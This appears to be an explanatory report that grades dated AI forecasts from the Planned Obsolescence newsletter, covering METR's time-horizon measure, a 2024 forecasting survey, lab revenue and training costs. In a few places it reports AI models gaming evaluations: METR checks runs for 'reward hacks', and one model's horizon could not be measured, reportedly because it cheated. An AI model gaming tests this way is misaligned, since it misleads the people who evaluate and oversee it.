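# Forecasts in the Planned Obsolescence newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper

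## What Planned Obsolescence is and how its forecasts can be checked

*Planned Obsolescence* is a newsletter about the future of artificial intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, and Kelsey Piper, a journalist, started it in 2023. Some of its essays contain dated predictions about how language models will score on tests, what the largest ones will cost to train, how much revenue AI companies will earn, and when AI might do AI research without human help. Some of those dates have passed, and others fall at the end of December 2026.

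### Authors and history

In 2023 Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Piper wrote for the news site Vox. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, and in 2024 she led the grantmaker's funding of technical AI safety work. In 2020 she wrote a long report on when AI might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

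In their announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra and Piper said that much of their thinking about AI was either unwritten or stuck inside long technical documents. They wanted the newsletter to make it accessible, mostly to people who don't read that forum or LessWrong, another site where people argue about AI risk. In the first post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra wrote that the aim was to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

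The early posts contain few predictions. Those that Cotra and Piper listed at launch include *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, *Playing the training game* and *Training AIs to help us align AIs*. These posts are about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and none makes a forecast that can be scored. The forecasts came later in 2023, in posts on how fast language models were improving. Piper co-drafted some of those posts, so the 2023 forecasts are partly joint work. The numerical forecasts from 2024 onward are Cotra's own.

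For its first years, *Planned Obsolescence* was a separate website that ran on the publishing software Ghost. Cotra and Piper described it there as a blog written primarily by the two of them, with guest posts possible. Each post also had an audio version, read by a synthetic copy of its author's voice. The newsletter is now on Substack at the same web address. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists Substack as its platform and Cotra as its only author.

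One of the founders told a reader at the launch that they were aiming for "a pretty high post volume". They kept that up for about half a year. In Ghost's *Planned Obsolescence* listing, the last regular post, *Scale, schlep, and systems*, is dated October 10, 2023. The only later entries are two guest posts by Luca Righetti, from August and November 2024, about how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. In early January 2026, Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, announced the move to Substack. By then Cotra was calling it "an occasional newsletter about AI futurism" with herself as editor. The newsletter has been more active since the move, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was still considering new evidence in November.

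The newsletter published no new forecasts by either founder between October 2023 and January 2026. Cotra made one set of predictions during that period, in December 2024, but she submitted it to someone else's survey and wrote about it in the newsletter only after the results were in.

### What makes a forecast checkable

One of the 2023 posts, as summarized in Cotra and Piper's *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, argued that a lab with AI good enough to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that such AIs, if they did AI research, could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The claim includes two numbers but no calendar date, because the year starts only when some lab has such an AI. Until then, no result counts for or against the claim, so while it may be a good argument, it isn't a forecast for any particular year.

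A forecast needs a date and a result that someone will measure by a rule fixed beforehand. For example, "revenue in 2026" could mean everything a company earned over the year or its annualized December revenue, which is the December figure multiplied by twelve. If the company's monthly sales triple over the year at a steady rate, the second number is more than 50% larger than the first.

Most of Cotra's numerical forecasts also include a median, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Many include a 20th and an 80th percentile as well. Cotra thinks there is a 20% chance that the result will fall below the 20th percentile, a 20% chance that it will fall above the 80th, and a 60% chance that it will fall between them.

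A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss about 40% of the time. If a forecaster gives such ranges for ten unrelated quantities and judges the uncertainty perfectly, then on average two results will fall below their ranges, two above and six inside. If all ten fell inside, the ranges were probably too wide, because that would happen only about six times in a thousand with well-judged ranges.

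With so few forecasts, luck still matters a lot. The same perfect forecaster would miss two to six out of ten about 90% of the time. Forecasts about AI are also related to one another. A year of unusually fast progress will tend to raise both test scores and sales, so several misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake. Still, results that keep landing above the forecaster's median, year after year and on different subjects, are a sign that the forecaster's estimates are too low.

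For anything that grows by doubling, it makes more sense to judge a forecast's miss as a ratio than as a difference. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at her January forecast, which gave a median of 24 hours for one measure of AI ability at the end of 2026, with a range from around 15 to around 40 hours. The top of that range is about 16 hours above the median and the bottom is about 9 hours below it, but the ratios are similar, since 40 is just under 1.7 times 24 and 24 is 1.6 times 15.

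Some forecasts give a probability for a single event, and these are the hardest to grade. If the event doesn't happen, people who gave it a 1%, 10% or 30% chance all got the outcome they expected. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whose probabilities were most accurate.

### METR's 50% time horizon

The 24 hours in that forecast are a 50% time horizon, a measure devised at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's researchers used human working time because they wanted to compare weak models from 2019 and current ones on the same scale. Ordinary AI tests are poorly suited to this, because the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two, and scores on different tests are hard to compare.

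Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of thirty.

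Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then did most of the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person doesn't raise much. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used their own estimates.

Next the AI models tried the same tasks, about eight times each. (METR now does six runs.) Every run counts as a success or a failure, and METR's staff look through the suspicious ones for "reward hacks", where the model has got the score by a trick without doing the work. The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

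$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit gives the values of $\beta$ and $h$ that best match the model's record. The value of $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

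A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. Assuming a factor of five, a model should succeed on about 65% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and about 35% of tasks twice as long as that horizon.

The measure describes how hard the tasks are, but people most often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved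 the rest some of the time.

The human in the comparison is also someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues timed real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks are nearly all technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, estimated that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. The same author pointed out that people can't safely hand over all work shorter than a model's horizon, since some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

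### How far the measure can settle a forecast

A single horizon estimate is imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when Cotra made the January forecast, METR estimated four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The upper bound is high because the test includes few long tasks, and a strong model fails few of the tasks it is given. Small choices in the analysis can then change the estimate too. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%.

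The trend across models is much more robust than individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, this time including the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical variation between people, would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. This makes Cotra's forecast of 24 hours harder to score, because it was about the single highest horizon on a certain day. A result of 20 or 30 hours would be indistinguishable from 24, though a result of 100 hours would be a miss.

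Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale is more regular past half an hour, which is reassuring for forecasts about 2026.

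METR's measurements also have an upper limit. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had then, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. Checking the forecast properly would require longer tasks, which would make the test somewhat different. After a smaller revision in January, METR (2026) reported that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a more ambitious revision in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended. METR also doesn't measure every model, so the longest horizon it has reported may not belong to the most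 capable system.

Cotra now works at METR, as she mentioned in the March post, so she is forecasting results that her own colleagues produce. They choose the tasks, decide which models to test and publish the number that settles one of the main forecasts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is a METR analysis she co-wrote in November. She is not among the eleven contributors to that month's capability update, and when she discussed another METR report in November, the post opened with a note that she had not worked on it and was giving her own opinions. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can redo the calculations, as ErnestScribbler did. Nothing suggests that her position has affected a result.

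## The forecasts that came due by the end of 2025

The two 2023 posts with dated forecasts appeared in August and October. Most of those forecasts came due by the end of 2025, as did all of Cotra's forecasts in the survey she answered in December 2024.

### Why Cotra expected another surprise

In *Language models surprised us*, Cotra (2023) argued that forecasters had badly underestimated language models and were about to do so again. Much of her evidence came from two tests. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer itself. When the tests were new, the best scores were 44% on MMLU and about 7% on MATH.

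In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks as of June 2022. Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, paid for it. The entrants were superforecasters, people who regularly out-predict experts. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH.

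The MATH result depended on lucky timing, because it came from a single model, Google's Minerva, and the paper on it appeared one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Google had published two days later, the superforecasters' forecast of 13% would have been too high, judging by published scores. Their longer-range forecast of 52% by 2025 would still have been wrong.

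Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, thought Cotra had exaggerated how hard MATH was. He had downloaded the problems and found that many, perhaps most, were "plug-and-chug" exercises. Cotra had cited scores of 40% to 90% for computer science students, but those students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. Barnett's objection is a good reason to be less impressed by a model that scores 50%. But the superforecasters were predicting a score on a fixed set of problems, so if those problems were easy, their guess of 13% was even worse.

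Cotra also used AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python algorithms around 2026, and it did so in 2021. In mid-2022 they thought a passable high-school history essay was still years away, but ChatGPT could write one a few months later.

But some forecasters had already adjusted. In mid-2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, both fairly near the middle of his predicted range. The earlier misses on benchmarks therefore gave little reason to expect new ones. Cotra's main argument for expecting another surprise was about money.

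### The billion-dollar training run

In late 2022, superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030. Both groups' answers fell between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra thought that the cost of the largest run would "probably cross $1 billion by 2025" and that the extra spending would bring another leap in ability like the one of the previous 18 months.

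In a comment under Cotra's post, Lukas Finnveden listed the arguments tournament participants gave for low numbers. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that big companies were cutting budgets, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset any growth in the models. Some also expected a shortage of text to keep the models small. The experts had started with much higher numbers than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. Finnveden thought even the experts' initial numbers looked too low.

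Cotra didn't define the cost of a run, and the leading American labs don't usually publish it, but hardware prices allow a rough estimate. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, mention that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Those chips would have cost $1 billion at $10,000 each, and H100s sold for more than twice that price. If the cost of a run means the price of the hardware a lab bought to do it, Cotra's forecast came true about a year before its deadline. This is the most generous way to count, because a lab can use the same chips for many runs.

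The narrowest estimate counts only the cost of the computing time used in the final run. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used a similar measure in a bet about AI progress, where one condition was a run on hardware that would cost $1 billion from competitive cloud providers. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the whole cluster costs $6 million a day, and one run would have to occupy it for five and a half months to reach $1 billion. A run of two or three months would cost about $360 million to $540 million. Some labs had larger clusters by late 2025, so a final run of $1 billion is possible, but a few hundred million dollars seems the safer guess. By this measure, the forecast is unconfirmed and may well have been too early.

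Cotra was probably right if we count total development cost, which also includes failed runs, experiments and salaries. At the same rental price, a year on the cluster costs about $2.2 billion, so a lab that used it for six months of experiments and training on one model would spend over $1 billion before paying any researchers.

The tournament's forecast was wrong in every respect. The cluster would use $100 million of computing time in 17 days and $180 million in 30, so by the end of 2024 a month of training on it could cost as much as the forecasters expected the largest run of 2030 to cost. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant gave the superforecasters' views on AI little weight, partly because their compute forecasts had been "very wrong", and that seems fair.

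The predicted leap in ability is harder to grade because Cotra didn't say what would count as a leap. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what models from billion-dollar runs would be able to do. Models did become far more capable by the end of 2025, but it's less clear that bigger training runs were the reason.

### Scale and schlep

In *Scale, schlep, and systems* (October 2023), Cotra and Piper described where they thought progress would come from. "Scale" means training larger models on more data with more computation, and using that computation more efficiently. "Schlep" is the tedious work of making a language model useful, such as writing better prompts, connecting it to web search, fine-tuning it (training it further on a small amount of well-chosen data) and building a decent product around it. They thought scale had driven far more of the progress up to then, but that schlep alone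 would probably bring major economic change within a decade, even if nobody ever trained anything larger than GPT-4.

Their main example of schlep was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model normally commits to each word as it produces it, so writing out the steps lets it work through the problem before it has to answer. Cotra and Piper suspected that, more generally, models would do better whenever they could spend more effort on a hard question. They imagined a model with separate outputs for its answer and its private reasoning, or one that could spend days on a single question while writing notes to itself. They also expected larger models to gain more from this, since chain-of-thought prompting only worked on models above a certain size.

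The post contains seven claims that someone could test, at least in principle:

| Claim in October 2023 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 will do much better than GPT-4 on most tests of world knowledge, practical reasoning, mathematics and science | Broadly right, but smaller reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics |
| The same will happen again with GPT-5 | Right, though GPT-5 also relied on trained reasoning |
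| Large gains from scale will continue for at least another hundredfold increase | Unsettled, because other methods improved at the same time |
| Models will probably do better if they can work longer on hard questions | Right |
| Better prompting, fine-tuning and scale will make AI agents a lot better | Right about the agents |
| Agents and other systems built on GPT-4-level models could be much more useful in five years | Due in October 2028 |
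| Schlep alone would bring major economic change within a decade | Due in 2033, and hard to test now that larger models exist |

The claim about longer thinking has held up best. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since early 2022, but according to FAR.AI's *AI in 2025*, extensive training to improve that reasoning only appeared in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek soon had their own versions. These "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the chains that end in a correct answer, so the model gradually learns which approaches work. Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) describes that year's progress as coming increasingly from what models did before answering, such as taking extra steps, checking their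 work and trying alternatives.

Cotra and Piper discussed longer thinking and fine-tuning separately. They treated longer thinking mainly as something to arrange with prompts and scratchpads when using a model, and fine-tuning mainly as a way to get the kind of answers people want. Reasoning models came from fine-tuning the thinking itself. This training can also take a great deal of computation, so it doesn't fit neatly under either scale or schlep. The post was right that models would benefit from thinking for longer, but a reader in 2023 would have expected the big step to be GPT-4.5, and it turned out to be o1 and its successor o3.

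Agents improved a lot too. The best-known one in 2023 was Auto-GPT, and its users complained that it kept doing more research instead of starting the task. In March 2024, a coding agent called Devin solved about 14% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. By the end of 2025, the best system solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of problems that had been checked. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the choice of problems can't explain a gap that large.

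Some people doubt how much of this was general ability. *AI in 2025: gestalt* attributes 25% of the year's apparent progress, "with low confidence", to each of four sources: real general improvement, test questions leaking into the training data, tuning to particular benchmarks, and reinforcement learning on narrow tasks. The split matters here because Cotra and Piper predicted that models would get better at reasoning in messy situations, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that.

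### The survey of December 2024

The survey that Cotra answered on December 13, 2024 asked for numbers, so it is much easier to grade. AI Digest, a project of a team called Sage, ran it from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people took part. Five questions were about benchmarks and four about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The others were about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the answers once the year was over:

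| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
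| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk reaches medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk reaches high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion risk reaches high | Medium | 40% chance | Void |
| Its model-autonomy risk reaches medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

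In her January 2026 review, Cotra wrote that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She thought she had done fine on the risk levels and had expected somewhat too much public concern. She said she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion. She noted that overestimating benchmark progress and underestimating revenue is the reverse of the usual story, in which people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice.

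Some of the results are less solid than they look in the table. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and nobody had run the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The Cybench starting point was out of date because, without the organizers knowing, a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the chemical and biological question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition.

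### What o3 did to the forecasts

About a week after Cotra submitted her forecasts, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI said scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. The median forecast among people who had answered before the announcement was below 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 exceeded it a year early. People who answered after the announcement guessed slightly too high. OpenAI's figure also gave them a slightly high starting point, since Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, ran its own tests and put o3 nearer 19%.

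Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues explain that this was the best of five attempts, and the survey accepted only single attempts. Anyone who extrapolated from 71.7% started too high, which may partly explain why the median forecast overshot. Cotra answered too early to make that mistake, so her high benchmark forecasts need another explanation. Other people who expected fast progress also overestimated it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid AI development.

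Cotra still finished third, even though people who answered before o3 was announced were less likely to rank high. Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Thomas Larsen 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after the announcement, so only two of the 15 people ahead of Larsen, including Cotra, had answered before it. Early entrants made up a third of the 413 people on the leaderboard, so about five of them would have been in the top 15 if timing made no difference.

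To finish third, Cotra only had to be less wrong than other forecasters. Forecasts made before o3 were generally lower than later ones, and even the overall median fell short of the result on four of the five benchmarks, though only just on two of them. Cotra's high expectations probably made up for some of the news she lacked. Her revenue forecast was poor, but it was still closer to the result than at least half of the entries, because the median was $16 billion. She also seems to have avoided very low scores on the other questions, which matters because leaderboard scores run from about 2 at the top to about −6 at the bottom.

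### The revenue miss

Cotra first explained her revenue forecast by saying that she had misread the question. She had thought it asked for total revenue for 2025, which was in fact close to $17 billion. But she then realized she must have taken the starting figure in the survey and multiplied it by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. That method gives an annualized figure whether or not the forecaster has understood the question.

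The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low. It combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI from August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic and $100 million for xAI. OpenAI was growing fast, so its August figure was well out of date by December. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. From that starting point, revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, compared with about 6.5-fold from the survey's figure.

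Cotra remembered the starting figure as about $4.5 billion, so her forecast implied growth of roughly 3.8 times. The same growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, and the actual result would have been about 1.3 times her forecast instead of 1.8 times. She concluded that with the right baseline she would have been only somewhat too low. That is reasonable, although it assumes she would have picked the same multiple after seeing the higher figure.

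A better baseline alone wouldn't have fixed most other entrants' revenue forecasts. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They were also overconfident. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with between 70% and 87% on the benchmarks. Most entrants expected very rapid progress, and half predicted machines that could do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030, but they still didn't expect AI companies to sell so much.

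## The forecasts for 2026 and where they stood in December

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a new set of predictions in the newsletter, this time on questions she had chosen. Their deadline is just before midnight Pacific time on December 31. Five concern quantities that someone already measures, and ten concern particular tasks. In the rest, she gives small probabilities to extreme events, such as a 10% chance that AI research becomes fully automated.

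### The five numbers

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Value when Cotra made the forecast | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | about 15 to 40 hours | About a working week (November) |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 154 | 169 | None given | Undecided |
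| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | Anthropic alone at about $68 billion (third quarter) |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | about 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% | Undecided |
| Net favorability of AI | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Undecided |

Revenue was the question Cotra had got most wrong for 2025, and her new forecast contains an arithmetic mistake. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, which was her best guess for growth in 2025, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. Following her reasoning, the median should have been about $152 billion, nearly 40% higher than the one she published.

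The published median will probably turn out too low. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter. That is $68 billion a year, already more than Cotra's 20th percentile for all three companies. If Anthropic stopped growing, OpenAI and xAI would need $42 billion between them to bring the total to $110 billion. But Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% since the previous quarter, and another quarter of growth at that rate would bring Anthropic alone to $100 billion a year. That may not happen, because growth is slowing from 144% the quarter before.

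The ECI is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, 37 of them in January. The top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and Cotra extended that trend to 169. She calculated that this would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, the very hard mathematics test from the 2025 survey, though she expected more like 80% because progress usually slows as a test nears its ceiling. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index. Hong also tried those two and four other models on real work from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee, so even an ECI far above 169 wouldn't show that a model can do an office job.

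Both opinion forecasts were close to "no change". The favorability figure came from a poll by David Shor in which optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points and 24% were unsure. The result surprised Cotra, given how much she heard worries about AI's effect on jobs, the environment and artists, but she thought people liked the products and would continue to. This forecast can only be scored if someone runs a similar poll near the end of the year. The other forecast uses Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem. Cotra found this measure awkward because it misses everyone who ranks AI second or third, and she would have preferred to forecast AI's median rank among issues.

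### Extrapolating the time horizon

The time-horizon forecast was in trouble within weeks. On March 5 Cotra went back over it and found several mistakes in how she had extended the trend. If a horizon of $h_0$ doubles every $d$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Cotra started from about five hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 0.58 years, a year contains 1.72 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 3.3. The result depends heavily on which years the doubling time comes from:

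| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 0.58 years (212 days) | about 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 0.32 years (118 days) | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

In January she had made the calculation in her head, rounding the long-run trend to two doublings a year. That gave 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because progress might have sped up. She hadn't worked out what the faster trend since 2024 implied, though she says she took it "pretty seriously" at the time. Continuing that trend would have given a figure above her 80th percentile of 40 hours.

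She had also set the starting date too late. Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, so the forecast covered about 13 months of progress, not 12. Because the horizon doubles every few months, the extra five weeks raise the three results in the table to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

Cotra concluded that she should have used only the previous year to forecast the next one, which isn't obviously a good general rule, because a single year contains few models and may be unusual. There was a reasonable case for caution in January, though it turned out to be wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. He explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) that he thought some of the gains in 2025 came from easy wins in reinforcement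 learning and from spending more to run models on each task. By March he expected progress in 2026 to be decently faster than in 2025.

### The March revision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had expanded its set of tasks since first testing Opus 4.5, which raised its estimate for that model to about five hours and 20 minutes. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was more than twice as long.

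Cotra was more impressed by the individual tasks than by the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally. METR's set had 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time. It solved each of the other ten between one and five times, so its overall success rate on the long tasks was between 30% and 65%. That is less dramatic than 14 out of 19, but still remarkable for a model released five weeks into the forecast period.

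With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. She now guessed that they would succeed half the time at tasks of over 100 hours, if that could be measured. Progress wouldn't have to speed up further for this to happen. Three doublings from 12 hours give 96, and at the 2025 pace three doublings take ten and a half months.

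### Why the measure was breaking down

Cotra suspected that nobody would be able to measure it, and results for the next few models supported this. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours. In June METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert attributes this to the model cheating.

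Cotra sees an advantage in those wide intervals. On an ordinary test, the margin of error shrinks as a model approaches 100%, so the score looks more precise just when the test can no longer measure how good the model is. A time horizon has no maximum, so its uncertainty grows instead.

The human times were also a weak point. People had been timed on only five of the 19 longest tasks, and METR's staff had estimated the times for the rest. Writing more long tasks helps with the first problem but makes this one worse, because paying skilled engineers to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

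Cotra's third reason would apply even with unlimited money. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project can usually be divided among several people, and a project of several years nearly always is. She compares many of these big projects to an elementary school test made up of 100 tasks of thirty seconds each. Her colleague Tom Cunningham gives the example of counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*. It might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in a minute.

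If big projects are mostly bundles of smaller ones, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without the model getting much better at any single piece. Cunningham suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. Cotra doubted that dividing projects this way would ever work perfectly, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that people can do without seeing the whole might itself take two months. But she thought it might work surprisingly often for software.

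### Software tasks that are cheap to check

Greenblatt's evidence suggests that, for one kind of software work, AI's 50% horizon had passed 100 hours before Cotra revised her forecast. He looked at tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. As of March 1, he tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models on such tasks somewhere between a month and several years. That is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and he thought well over 100 times longer was plausible. He had previously expected it to be four times longer.

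This is because the AI can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad early decision wastes time but doesn't ruin the project, because the tests keep exposing the problems it causes. Developers can also train models on these tasks more easily because they can score the results automatically.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects, with some reminders. One of the programs matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. He also gave the models an AI research problem that people had already worked hard on. They made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress on it, because they were bad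 at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Redwood Research doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check how much work they involved. The estimates also fall sharply if the AI has to be more reliable. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Still, even if the gap between types of task were much smaller than he estimates, the choice of tasks could affect the measured horizon more than a year of progress does. METR could have got a result above 100 hours in March by choosing tasks that were easier to check.

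### METR's November measurements

METR did change its tasks, but it added ones that are harder to check as well as longer ones. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new set. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

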